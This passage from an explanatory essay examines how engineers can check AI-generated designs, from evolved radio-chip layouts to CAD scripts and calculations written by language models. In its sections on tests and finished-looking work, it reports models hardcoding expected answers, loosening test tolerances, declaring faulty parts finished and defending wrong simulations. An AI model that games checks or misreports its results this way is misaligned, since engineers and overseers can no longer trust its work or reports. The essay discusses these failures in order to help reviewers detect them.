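More recent work applies similar searches to radio chips, which combine transistors with metal structures that guide, split and filter signals. Engineers usually choose these structures from a library of regular shapes and adjust their dimensions. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a program that can choose almost any pattern of metal.

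Their method combines an evolutionary algorithm with a surrogate, a neural network that predicts how a metal pattern will transmit and reflect signals. The algorithm keeps the patterns whose predicted behaviour is closest to the requirement, and produces a design in minutes. The team designed separate metal structures and complete broadband circuits, and fabricated some of the designs. The chips performed about as well as the network had predicted.

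*Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) describes a metal pattern that joins the two branches of an amplifier. Each square in its 15 × 15 grid is either metal or empty, so there are 2²²⁵ possible patterns, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷. The network learned from about 75,000 circuits, which the researchers expanded to 600,000 samples, so nobody has simulated almost any of the patterns the search considers. The approach can still produce working hardware. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) reports a measured output of 44 ± 0.3 dBm, or about 25 watts to within 7%, across the amplifier's frequency range.

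Kaushik Sengupta, who led the Princeton work, told The Engineer that people "cannot really understand them, but they can work better". According to the magazine, the method can also produce faulty arrangements and elements that don't work, and Sengupta said that human designers still have to correct some pitfalls. Designers who can't understand a layout presumably have to find most of those faults by simulation and measurement. But measurements of a few selected chips are weak evidence of how often the method produces a bad layout.

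The group has since automated more of the work. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) adds a program that learns by trial and error to choose the circuit and its component values. The inverse method then designs the metal structures between the components. The paper reports measurements of fabricated chips and describes many of the designs as non-intuitive. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* reports a grant of nearly $10 million for further development.

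Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi, at the University of Southern California, get similarly strange layouts without a neural network. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes how their program starts from a readable shape such as a spiral, then adds or removes metal squares at random. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if performance improves. The layouts can use up to seven metal layers, and a single component has about 10³²⁴ possible configurations. Chenna estimates that producing enough training data for a network would take decades. A commercial foundry has made the chips with standard processes. Hashemi has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years and says he cannot explain why the program's designs are better than his. The opacity comes from the search, so replacing a learned predictor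 with a conventional simulator does not remove it.

### Why a search finds errors in its predictor

Any search tends to pick designs that its predictor overestimates, as the wing optimizer did. This happens even when the predictor is right on average.

Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 brackets, and every one of them can really carry 100 kilonewtons. A surrogate estimates their strengths with errors that follow a normal distribution, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5%. The average of the 1,000 estimates will be very close to 100, but the engineer picks the bracket with the highest estimate. The largest of 1,000 standard normal values is 3.24 on average, so the expected estimate for that bracket is

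100 × (1 + 0.05 × 3.24) ≈ 116 kilonewtons.

The apparent best is overrated by about 16%. If the job requires 110 kilonewtons, the engineer will probably accept this bracket, although none of the 1,000 can carry that load. Searching longer makes the problem worse:

| Equally good designs compared | Average of the largest standard normal value | Overestimate with 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
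| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 24.3% |

More tests on randomly chosen brackets would not reveal this, because the surrogate's average error on them really is zero.

Real designs usually differ in quality, and then part of the apparent advantage is genuine. If true strengths have a standard deviation τ and the errors have a standard deviation σ, both normally distributed, the genuine share is on average

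τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If τ and σ are both 5 kilonewtons, the best of 1,000 brackets appears to be about 23 kilonewtons stronger than average, but only half of that advantage is real. The search has found a better bracket, but its predicted strength is too high for the engineer to rely on.

The calculation also assumes independent errors. Similar designs tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 variants of one bracket may amount to only a few independent tries. But a search can also move away from the training data to designs where errors are much larger. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in radio circuits, where a surrogate's errors can lead an optimizer to structures that fail in full simulation. In one of its layouts, adding a single square of metal substantially changed how much signal passed through. A network that mostly interpolates between training examples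 can easily miss such a change.

Even a physical measurement can mislead a search. Thompson's measuring circuit responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that just connected its input to its output got a small positive score. The algorithm could not get past these useless circuits until he corrected the measurement with two constants that differed by less than 1%.

A better simulator inside the search reduces the problem. In active learning, engineers simulate promising candidates during the search and add the results to the training data, which improves the surrogate where the search is heading. Prousali and Tsitsos (2026), in *Surrogate-Based EM Design of RF and Microwave Components*, found in a systematic review that designers of radio components use this less often than optimisation alone. Saha and colleagues' method has a generator turn noise into several candidate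 layouts at once. At selected steps the simulator evaluates the candidates, and the program corrects each one:

corrected layout = proposed layout + ρK × (required response − simulated response).

The program estimates K from how differences between the candidates' layouts relate to differences in their simulated responses. The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Correcting eight candidates at ten steps would take 80 simulations, plus a final one for each candidate. The search can still produce layouts that appear to perform well only because of errors in the simulator.

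### Checking with an independent solver

Once the search has produced a design, an engineer can analyse it with a solver that the search did not use. For the bracket above, a second estimate with independent errors would average 100 kilonewtons, which would reveal the overestimate. If the two methods' errors have the same spread and a correlation r, the second estimate will on average still contain a fraction r of the overestimate. With r = 0.5, it would be about 108 kilonewtons. Engineers rarely know r, but they can usually lower it by changing the mesh, element type and physical assumptions as well as the software.

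Testing a design in the simulator that produced the training data is a weaker check. Shi, Wei and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET*, trained a network on 300 simulations of a transistor with a channel one molecular layer thick. They used its predictions to enlarge the data for a second network, which proposes a transistor for a required performance. They then ran the proposals through the original simulator and found an average deviation of 5.46% from the targets. This is good evidence about the networks, but it cannot reveal an error in the simulator. Shi and colleagues calibrated the simulator against real transistors at low drain voltage, and acknowledge that this is weaker evidence of its accuracy at high electric fields or with heating. A design for those conditions could pass the same check and perform quite differently in reality.

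Engineers can also reintroduce the selection problem by accident. Suppose a company runs the independent solver on the 20 best candidates and chooses the one with the highest result. If the solver's errors have a standard deviation of 2% and the candidates are equally good, the winner's result will be 3.7% too high on average. The company therefore needs to get the figure it relies on from a fresh analysis or a physical test.

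Checking a design with an independent solver won't reveal errors caused by physics that both programs leave out. Saha and colleagues call the simulator the "final guarantee of correctness" in their design process, which is too strong for a safety-relevant product. A simulator could also wrongly reject a circuit that works, as a standard logic simulation of Thompson's circuit could, because it would omit the influence of the unconnected cells.

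### Testing the physical object

A physical test includes all the relevant physics, whether or not anyone knows about it. Researchers at the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering, shared by Florida A&M University and Florida State University, used simulation and gradient-based optimisation, without a learned predictor, to design a device that splits a 10-gigahertz signal. They then 3D-printed it. The college's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that measurements confirmed the device worked as intended. An engineer with the overrated bracket could similarly load several specimens until they break. Failures near 100 kilonewtons would reveal the error without anyone having to find its cause.

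A test covers only the specimens and conditions the engineer chose. Thompson physically tested his circuits in every generation, but always on the same chip in the same room. If a search uses measurements like this, the final test needs a specimen the search never used.

Tests also miss behaviour that the specification doesn't mention. Thompson's score depended only on the two tones. When he later tried other frequencies, the output was steady above 4.5 kilohertz and below 1.6, but switched back and forth in between. That was harmless for his purpose, but it could be a serious fault in a product that sometimes received a 3-kilohertz signal. An amplifier can also meet its requirements across the specified band and still oscillate at a frequency outside it. Designers know from experience where to look for such faults in a familiar circuit, but with an unexplained one they need to test much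 more widely beyond the normal operating range. They also need to write down what the product must never do, as well as what it must do.

Slow processes such as corrosion and fatigue are harder to test. Accelerated tests save time by using higher loads or temperatures, but engineers usually need to understand how a part wears out before they can use the results to estimate how long it will last in service.

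### Varying tolerances and the environment

Thompson planned to make later circuits less fragile by testing each candidate on about ten chips of the same type from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so this would not slow the search. He thought the plan would probably work.

An engineer can apply the same idea to a finished design by listing everything that will vary in manufacture and use. For a bracket, the list might include wall thickness, material strength, bolt tightness, temperature and load direction. With ten such quantities, testing every combination of high and low values takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 simulations. These combinations can miss a worst case in the middle of a range, such as a vibration frequency at which the part resonates. Random combinations help find such cases, and the earlier limit for failure-free tests applies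 to them if they reflect the variation in real production.

For a 15 × 15 metal pattern, an engineer can start with manufacturing errors that shift all the edges in or out. The engineer can then change each square in turn, which takes 225 simulations, or every pair of squares, which takes 25,200. At ten minutes per simulation, the single changes take about a day and a half and the pairs take 175 days. The learned predictor would be faster, but it is a poor choice for this check because it is least reliable for such small changes.

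The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering claims that devices from its method keep performing well despite small manufacturing variations. Before relying on this claim, an engineer would need to know how large those variations were and compare them with the factory's tolerances.

These tests miss conditions that nobody thought to vary. Thompson knew that temperature affects electronics, so he varied it, but an unexplained design may depend on something less obvious, such as the activity of a neighbouring component. If the search itself uses several chips and temperatures, as Thompson planned, the design may adapt to those particular ones. The final test therefore needs different chips and temperatures.

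### Restricting the search to forms that people can analyse

Before the search starts, a company can limit it to designs its engineers know how to analyse. According to Thompson, conventional designers keep circuits manageable by splitting a system into parts they can understand separately, restricting how the parts interact, and building larger systems from these parts in the same way. An evolutionary algorithm does not need these restrictions, but an engineer can impose them. For example, a bracket generator might use only straight ribs of uniform thickness between fixed bolt positions, so that an engineer can estimate the force in each rib by hand.

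Designers of radio circuits have long done this by fixing a template and letting the program adjust only its dimensions. A less strict method allows any shape but adds a penalty for irregular ones. The program then minimises

(deviation from required performance) + λ × (irregularity).

This resembles the penalty on size that Rudin uses to keep models readable. Saha and colleagues warn that the result depends strongly on λ and on how the designer defines irregularity, and that both can be hard to set for complex requirements.

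Some researchers are making the restrictions on a design adjustable. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper co-written by Sengupta on designing amplifiers with a "controllable architectural style", from classical to non-intuitive. With a control like this, a company could compare the best analysable design with the best unrestricted one. If the unexplained design is only 2% more efficient, the company probably has little reason to choose it for a safety-relevant product.

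A restricted search can miss better designs. The restriction also has to limit the search to designs that people can analyse. The USC program produces only layouts that a foundry can make, and its designers still can't explain them. Even a design that people can analyse is safe to rely on only if somebody does the analysis. Sleipner's tricell walls were simple enough to check with a one-line calculation, but nobody did it in time.

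### Failure analysis and maintenance

Safety engineers commonly use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list every part, its function, the ways it can fail and what each failure would do to the product. This analysis can go wrong when nobody knows what the parts do, as with Thompson's circuit. An analyst working from the wiring diagram would have concluded that the unconnected cells could fail without any effect, but the failure of at least one would have seriously affected the circuit.

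Engineers can find the effects of a part's failure without knowing its function by breaking one part at a time and measuring the result. Thompson's program did roughly this. Fixing each of 100 cells at 0 and then at 1 takes 200 tests, or about 17 minutes at five seconds each. Testing every pair takes 19,800 tests and about 27 hours, and larger combinations soon become impractical. Combinations matter because some cells in one corner of Thompson's circuit had effects too small for his program to detect individually. When it had fixed all of them, the loss was quite noticeable, and he had to check these cells by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Engineers who tested only single failures could have listed every one of these cells as harmless. Ageing parts also tend to drift gradually, which a test with cells stuck at 0 or 1 does not reproduce.

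Diagnosis also becomes harder. A technician normally compares a measurement inside a faulty device with the value it should have, which the designer knows from the part's function. For an unexplained device, the only reference is measurements from working units. *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026) points to one way of collecting them, by measuring the electric field of a learned filter design. A company could store a field map of a good filter and compare it with that of a failed one. The difference would show where the behaviour had changed, which helps to locate a crack or a bad connection, though it might not explain the cause.

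Maintenance also depends on a spare part behaving like the original if it has the same part number. The score of Thompson's best circuit fell by 7% when it was moved to another region of the same chip, so a replacement for an unexplained component needs a test in its new place. It also needs a new test if the supplier changes the manufacturing process. Small design changes are difficult because engineers can't tell which other functions a local change will disturb. If they run the search again, it may produce a completely different layout, and the test evidence for the old one will no longer apply.

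Two devices can perform almost identically but have different internal layouts. *Algorithmic Design of Nonintuitive On-Chip Multilayered Passive Networks* uses the randomness of a search to create several such layouts as a way to disguise hardware. After a failure, investigators would need to know which layout was in the device, so the maintenance record has to identify it. Two different layouts installed as backups for each other may not fail independently, because both were approved using the same simulator.

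These difficulties are easier to manage when the unexplained part is small and replaceable and its overall function is clear. A technician can replace a faulty radio chip as a unit without knowing what each metal square does. A generated aircraft bracket is different, because inspectors have to look for cracks before it fails. They can do this without knowing why the generator put a rib in a particular place, but they need a stress analysis, supported by load tests, that shows where cracks are likely to start. If their instruments can't reach some of those places, the company should reject the shape, however well it performs.

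## Checking calculations, models and code written by language models

A calculation or script from a language model is easier to examine than an evolved circuit because an engineer can read it line by line, but reading often isn't enough. A script can run without errors and draw a plausible flange with its bolt holes in the wrong places, while the model's response describes the part as finished. How well an engineer can catch such mistakes depends largely on the kind of output, with formal proofs the easiest to check and lists of hazards the hardest.

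### Recent results on engineering tasks

In structural analysis, much of the recent progress seems to come from leaving the arithmetic to other software. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) reports that early studies found notable limitations in structural analysis by general-purpose models. A later system reliably wrote scripts for OpenSeesPy, a conventional analysis program, to analyse beams with various loads and supports. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) also favours this approach, because extra training on engineering material gives a model qualitative knowledge but not the numerical reliability that structural calculations need. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) divides the work further, with one stage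 that works out the information for the structural model from the user's request and another that turns it into a script for a particular program. An engineer can probably check a list of supports and loads more easily than the finished script.

Running to completion is weak evidence that a simulation's results are correct. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, tested an agent on 30 wind simulation tasks in OpenFOAM, an open-source flow solver. Some tasks require several runs that differ in one condition, such as surface roughness, while wind speed, direction and mesh stay the same. The agent could earn up to 60 of the 100 points for complete files and records. It could earn the other 40 only if an independent program could recompute its reported figures from the raw output and compare them with reference values.

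The agent reached at least 60 points on 28 tasks but earned points for its figures on only six. Qu and colleagues then added software that checked settings and files while the agent worked. With the same model and budget, the agent earned points for its figures on 17 tasks, though it got full marks on only three. It also took fewer steps, about 105 per task instead of 130.

According to *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), a language model can choose settings that are each valid but physically inconsistent together, assign a material to the wrong region, or break a working part of the input while repairing another. *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark for molecular simulations, found that when agents did obtain a number, it was most often wrong. For example, they might extract the wrong quantity or calculate over the wrong period.

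Results for computer-aided design (CAD) are mixed. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) compared 13 systems on 100 tasks in September 2026. The systems had to create or edit parts from written descriptions, or rebuild them from engineering drawings. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 61% overall and 85% on the 40 drawing tasks. If all tasks count equally, it averaged about 45% on the 60 written tasks. The score gives partial credit for similar geometry and matching dimensions, so the 61% is not the share of parts that were right.

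Language models can do well when each simulation takes a lot of computing time. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes a model that redesigned a stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open. It could change about 1,650 values in the CAD model and run only 15 simulations, but it reduced the quantity it was minimising by a third. The improvement also held in an independent, more detailed simulation of the stent's deployment. When a problem had fewer adjustable values than simulations, a good conventional optimiser did as well as the model.

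### Work that looks finished

Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, measured how often a model claims success when its part is wrong. They gave four models 13 written specifications, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, and three attempts at each. A program measured the resulting geometry. They counted an attempt as a silent failure if the model declared the part finished and it was a valid solid, but it failed at least one check.

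In one condition, each model wrote its script once. In another, it received measurements of its part, such as hole positions and volume, and could revise the script. It was not told whether the part was correct, and it could not declare the part finished until it had seen the measurements for the final version.

| Model | Correct, one attempt | Silently wrong, one attempt | Correct, with measurement | Silently wrong, with measurement |
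|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 46% | 21% | 62% | 3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 90% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 36% | 18% | 54% | 5% |
| **Qwen 3.7 Max** | 85% | 8% | 95% | 5% |

Overall, silent failures fell from 14.1% of attempts to 3.2%, and the share of "finished" claims that were correct rose from 64% to 96%. The improvement depended on a strict rule for declaring a part finished as well as on the measurements. When the models received the same measurements under an earlier, looser rule, 14 of 156 parts were silently wrong, compared with five under the strict rule. After a single attempt, a model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether the part was correct. DeepSeek V3.2 reported an average confidence of 0.99 but got 36% of its parts right.

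The 14.1% is uncertain because it comes from only 13 tasks (the 95% interval runs from 5.8% to 24.4%), and newer models were available by late 2026. The finding that it helps to measure before accepting will probably hold up longer than the rates.

### Formal proofs

In a formal proof, the claim and every step of the argument are written in a precise language, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules. Lean is a widely used system for this. The result of the check does not depend on who wrote the proof, so a model can write thousands of lines that no person reads.

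Suppose a controller opens valve A when switches x and s are both on, and valve B when y is on and s is off. An engineer wants to be sure that the valves never open together. They can't, because s would have to be on and off at once. Testing every combination would also work here, since three switches have only eight. A controller with 40 switches has about a trillion combinations, and a proof can cover them all. Tan notes that solvers for such problems can supply their answer with a certificate that an independent program then checks. In some cases that program has itself been formally proved correct.

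An engineer still has to read the claim being proved and confirm that the author added no assumptions. Lean, for example, lets an author declare a new axiom or leave a gap with a placeholder, and a reviewer can use Lean to list both. The valve proof also covers only signals, so if a valve stuck open after its signal went off, the conclusion would be false in the plant even though the proof was still valid. Questions about welds, soils or wear usually have no complete mathematical statement, so few can be answered with a formal proof.

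### Programs with tests

A test compares a program's output for a chosen input with a known answer, so it gives little evidence about the program's output for other inputs. Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a program that calculates the deflection of a cantilever, and tests it at lengths of 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. The quadratic fitted to those three lengths in the earlier example would pass all three tests exactly but underestimate the deflection at 4 metres by 23%.

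Some tests don't require knowing the correct answer. For example, in simple beam theory, doubling the length of a cantilever multiplies its deflection by eight. The quadratic gives this factor between 1 and 2 metres, but only about six between 2 and 4 metres. For CAD models, *CADEngBench* (2026) applies progressively stronger checks of whether the program runs, whether the part has the right geometry and meets the requirements, how it responds when someone changes a parameter, and how it performs in a finite element analysis.

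For hardware and its control software, Koch (2026) warns in *Agentic Agile-V* that "compilation is not proof" and proposes matching the evidence to the risk. Under this proposal, a throwaway prototype needs only a quick run, while safety-related work needs traceable requirements, independent tests and explicit sign-off, with simulation, formal checks or tests on the physical hardware where they apply. The reasoning is much like that of tool qualification, but Koch has not shown that the approach reduces errors.

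A model can also pass tests in ways that defeat their purpose. If it can read the three expected deflections, it can store them in the program. If it can edit the test file, it can loosen the tolerance from 1% to 50%. A model can do this without intending to deceive, because training often rewards passing tests, and a program that games them gets the same reward as one that works. Engineers can make this harder by keeping some tests where the model can't read or change them, and by choosing some test inputs after the model has finished.

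Gaming also makes published scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks properly, games the tests on 20 and fails the remaining 30. Its score is 70% if the testers count every pass and 50% if they count gamed passes as failures. Anyone who relies on such a score needs to know which rule the testers used.

Tests can be faulty even when nobody games them. Rodrigues and colleagues cite evidence that weak tests wrongly passed hundreds of solutions in SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, and they found similar faults in their own benchmark. When they tightened their checks and regraded 519 attempts, 18 changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. The original checks had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set.

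A co-author, an engineer who had written neither the specifications nor the grading program, also inspected 81 parts without seeing the program's verdicts, and disagreed with 14 of them. Ten of the disagreements were about one L-shaped bracket. Its specification gave a base of 60 × 40 mm and a wall 8 mm thick, but it was unclear whether the 40 mm included the wall. The program required an overall depth of 40 mm and the engineer expected 48 mm, so whichever reading a model followed, one of them would reject the part.

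### Calculations with a second method

Engineers rarely have a known answer to check a calculation against, but they can often calculate the same quantity another way. Suppose a language model writes an analysis script for a floor beam 6 metres long that carries 10 kilonewtons per metre. The support forces must add up to the total load of 60 kilonewtons, so a different sum would reveal a missing or doubled load.

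This check cannot reveal every error in the supports. If the script holds both ends rigidly, although the real beam merely rests on its supports, the forces still add up to 60. The bending moment at the middle is then

wL²/24 = 15 kilonewton-metres, instead of wL²/8 = 45,

where w is the load per metre and L the length. A hand calculation exposes the error, because the engineer has to decide how the ends are held before choosing a formula. But if the floor will really carry 15 kilonewtons per metre, both checks will miss the error unless someone goes back to the source of the load.

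*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) reports that its calculation engine agreed with textbook formulas to within 1% for simple beams, and with separate models in the commercial program ANSYS to within 2–3% for trusses, frames and a continuous beam. The researchers then recalculated eight of the ten cases from scratch in OpenSeesPy, and the error for beams stayed below 0.2%. These results support the engine's accuracy but provide little evidence about the language model that supplies its inputs.

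Asking a model to defend its answer is not an independent check. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that support a wrong simulation with sophisticated and consistent arguments. Further questions produce more justification but no correction. These arguments would be especially persuasive to someone new to the physics.

### Agreement between models

A company might instead give the same calculation to two language models and accept the result when they agree. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Tan, compared more than 350 language models and found that their errors were substantially correlated. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues (2025), also cited by Tan, found that models'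 mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Suppose each of two models is wrong on 10% of calculations. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% and both are right on 81%, so an answer on which they agree is wrong at most 1.2% of the time (1/82). Now suppose that whenever one model is wrong, there is a 50% chance that the other gives the same wrong answer, and otherwise the other is right. They then agree on a wrong answer in 5% of cases and on the right one in 85%, which gives

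P(wrong | they agree) = 0.05 / 0.90 = 5.6%.

Agreement between models has roughly halved the error rate, though the company might have expected it to fall by a factor of eight. More accurate models would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be even harder to find by comparing the models' outputs.

Disagreement is still useful because it shows that at least one answer is wrong. But a hand calculation or conventional solver is usually a better second method, since its errors are less likely to come from the same source as the model's.

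### Hazard analyses

In a hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong with a product and what harm could follow. A missing hazard is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong entry, because nothing on the page points to it. A program that checks whether every row of the table is complete will not detect the omission either, even if the missing hazard is the most serious one.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering. Models quickly produced useful candidate hazards, but studies that relied mainly on prompts also reported that models missed rare hazards, produced generic or duplicate entries, and suggested weak countermeasures. Many evaluations used public examples that may have been in the models' training data. A model that reproduces a published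 analysis of an infusion pump could do much worse on a new pump, where the danger might come from how its alarm fits into a nurse's routine.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend evaluating models on unpublished or newly built cases, with a reference analysis by experts. The experts' list can have gaps too. One rough way to estimate them is to have two people work separately and compare their lists. If one finds n₁ hazards, the other finds n₂ and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

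N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

If one person lists 40 hazards and another lists 30, with 24 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. The two lists contain 46 different hazards, so about four are probably missing from both. The formula assumes that each person finds hazards independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both people find the obvious hazards and miss the rare ones, the estimate is too low. With 29 in common, for example, it falls to about 41, the number of different hazards already on the two lists. The estimate would also be too low if an engineer read a model's list before writing their own.

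Models can also look for weaknesses in a safety case, the structured argument that a product is safe enough to use. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined 171 objections that models had written for a 2024 study. They concerned a car's adaptive cruise control and the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers had rated how well each objection explained what was wrong, where and why. Rohlinger and colleagues measured the reviewers' agreement with Cohen's kappa,

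κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matching ratings and p_e the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The two reviewers gave the same rating to 56% of the reasons behind the cruise-control objections. About 57% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa was slightly negative. The highest kappa for any part of either safety case was 0.44. Both reviewers gave most of the reasons top marks, which raises the agreement expected by chance and makes the low kappa a little less alarming. Rohlinger and colleagues also trained a program on ratings where the reviewers agreed. It may rate objections more consistently than people do, but that doesn't show that it can pick out the objections that matter.

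In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, review safety cases and similar arguments. The models found some real problems, but they also reported problems that didn't exist and made comments too general to be useful. Newer models may do better. It seems safer to use a model to add to an engineer's list of hazards than to declare the list complete, because a false problem wastes a reviewer's time, while a missed hazard can reach the product.

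### Tan's wing-spar study

Most projects combine several of these kinds of work. Tan therefore proposes deciding separately, for each unit of work, whether AI takes part and what must happen before anyone uses its output. He applied this to the structural analysis of a 2.4-metre aluminium segment of a wing spar, the main beam that runs along a wing. The segment had three stiffeners and four holes to save weight. He divided the work into 17 units before starting.

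| Type | How AI takes part | Units in the study |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | AI produces the output, and a fixed program accepts or rejects it | 1: writing the CAD program |
| **B** | AI produces the output, and a statistically calibrated test accepts or rejects it | None |
| **C, adjudicate** | AI drafts, and an authorised person accepts, revises or rejects | 4, including the acceptance criteria |
| **C, assist** | AI advises, and an authorised person does the work | 6, including interpretation of the results |
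| **D** | An established conventional tool does the work without AI | 6, including meshing and solving |
| **E** | AI does not take part, and people usually do the work | None |

The types are different kinds of assurance, so type A is not simply better than type C. If a conventional tool already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, engineers keep using that tool. Type B needs a steady supply of similar cases for calibration, which a single wing spar does not provide.

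Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the CAD program in about 40 seconds, without access to the checking program or to an existing reference design. The checking program ran the CAD program, read the resulting geometry file in a fresh process and made 23 checks. These covered the number and type of faces, the positions and radii of the holes, the stiffeners, the areas and the overall size. Positions had to be accurate to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The part passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. After three failures, an engineer would have written the program instead, subject to the same checks.

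Tan had also tested the checking program on 15 deliberately wrong versions of the reference design that he made, with errors such as a hole 1 mm out of place, a stiffener on the wrong side, or dimensions exported in millimetres instead of metres. The program rejected them all. One version had a misplaced hole but printed the correct overall dimensions, and the program rejected it because it measured the part and ignored the printed dimensions.

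Conventional software then analysed the spar on three meshes of increasing fineness. To pass, a stress had to be below its limit and change by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes. In the flange, the flat strip along the spar's edge, the highest stress that counted was 246.5 megapascals on the fine mesh, and the material yields at 469. The medium mesh had given 182.6 megapascals, about 26% less, so the change was well over the 5% allowed. If the stress rose by the same factor with each further refinement, it would exceed 469 after three more. The two results don't show whether it would keep rising or level off, so there was no settled value to compare with the limit.

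The stress in the stiffeners had not settled either. Tan referred all four stress criteria to engineering judgement. Buckling passed, with a settled safety factor of 4.8 against a required 1.5. A later check of the flange away from its ends found a change of only 0.2%, which suggests the flange problem was local. Tan did not use this result to change the verdict, because he had not included the check in the rules beforehand.

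The study is a single case, and Tan led it, approved the criteria and made the engineering judgements himself. One success gives almost no information about how often the model writes a correct program. By the earlier formula for failure-free tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 95%. Tan does not claim that the spar is safe or that the method saves time. The case shows that someone can write down in advance the conditions for accepting a result and then keep to them when the numbers look good.

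### When a sound check misses the requirement

Tan expected unreliable peaks where the spar was clamped, so the stress rule excluded a zone around that end. The peak that caused the trouble was at the other end, where the load entered the spar, and the rule did not cover that region. The software applied the rule correctly, but the rule left out part of what an engineer would want to know.

A requirement usually starts in ordinary language, such as "the spar must carry the load without permanent damage". Someone turns it into a formal specification that a computer can evaluate, and someone writes a program to check outputs against that specification. The program is sound if it accepts only outputs that meet the specification. Even a proof of soundness would not show that the specification expresses the requirement. Tan cites Zave and Jackson (1997), who argued that showing that a specification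 satisfies a requirement also takes knowledge about the world in which the product will operate.

This gap can make a faultless check worse than the process it replaces. Let a be the share of cases that the check accepts. Among the accepted cases, let γ be the share in which the AI's output meets the specification but not the requirement, and q the share that the old process would have got wrong. If the check is sound and rejected cases turn out as well as they did before, Tan shows that the share of correct results changes by

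a(q − γ).

Suppose the check accepts 80% of cases, and engineers using the old process would have made mistakes in 3% of those accepted. If γ is 1%, the new process raises the share of correct results by 1.6 percentage points. If γ is 5%, it lowers the share by 1.6 points, even though the checking program made no mistakes. A company also needs to estimate q, the engineers' error rate, for the accepted cases alone, because these may be easy cases that engineers rarely get wrong. Tan acknowledges that γ may be difficult or impossible to measure.

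A company can reduce the gap by tracing each clause of the requirement to a check, having a second person derive the specification independently, and trying examples that ought to fail. Tan warns that when people review only what the program does not check, anything missing from both the program's checks and the reviewer's instructions goes unchecked. In a real spar, for instance, the finish of a hole's edge affects how soon cracks start. A geometry check could miss a poor finish because the dimensions are correct, and the reviewer could assume that the program had checked the holes.

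## Keeping human review effective

A reviewer can have clear instructions and enough knowledge to find a mistake, and still approve it. Suppose a surrogate predicts a peak stress of 180 megapascals in a bracket whose limit is 220. The true stress is 240, and the engineer who approves the result could have found this out with an hour's work.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated answer without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. The engineer might notice a sharp corner of a kind the surrogate handles badly and still accept its estimate of 180. Complacency means checking too little because the tool has been right for so long. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number already seen. Without the tool, the engineer would have estimated 240 and rejected the bracket, but after seeing 180 they might estimate 210 and pass it. Nobody will have an hour to check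 this bracket if forty arrive that day.

### Why experience and training are not enough

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on how people work with automated systems and decision aids. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected experts, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Teams showed the same bias, so adding people did not reliably help.

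Much of this research used simulated cockpits and control rooms, where a person has seconds or minutes to react. An engineer reviewing a calculation can stop and think, so the effects may be weaker in design review. But most design offices also give reviewers several jobs at once. Telling reviewers to be more careful after a missed error probably does little.

Complacency is also partly a reasonable response to experience. If a tool is wrong once in 200 results, there is a 61% chance that a reviewer will find no errors in the first 100 checks (0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.61). Each check takes an hour and seems wasted. As the tool improves, its reviewers also get less practice at finding its errors.

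### What explanations do to a reviewer

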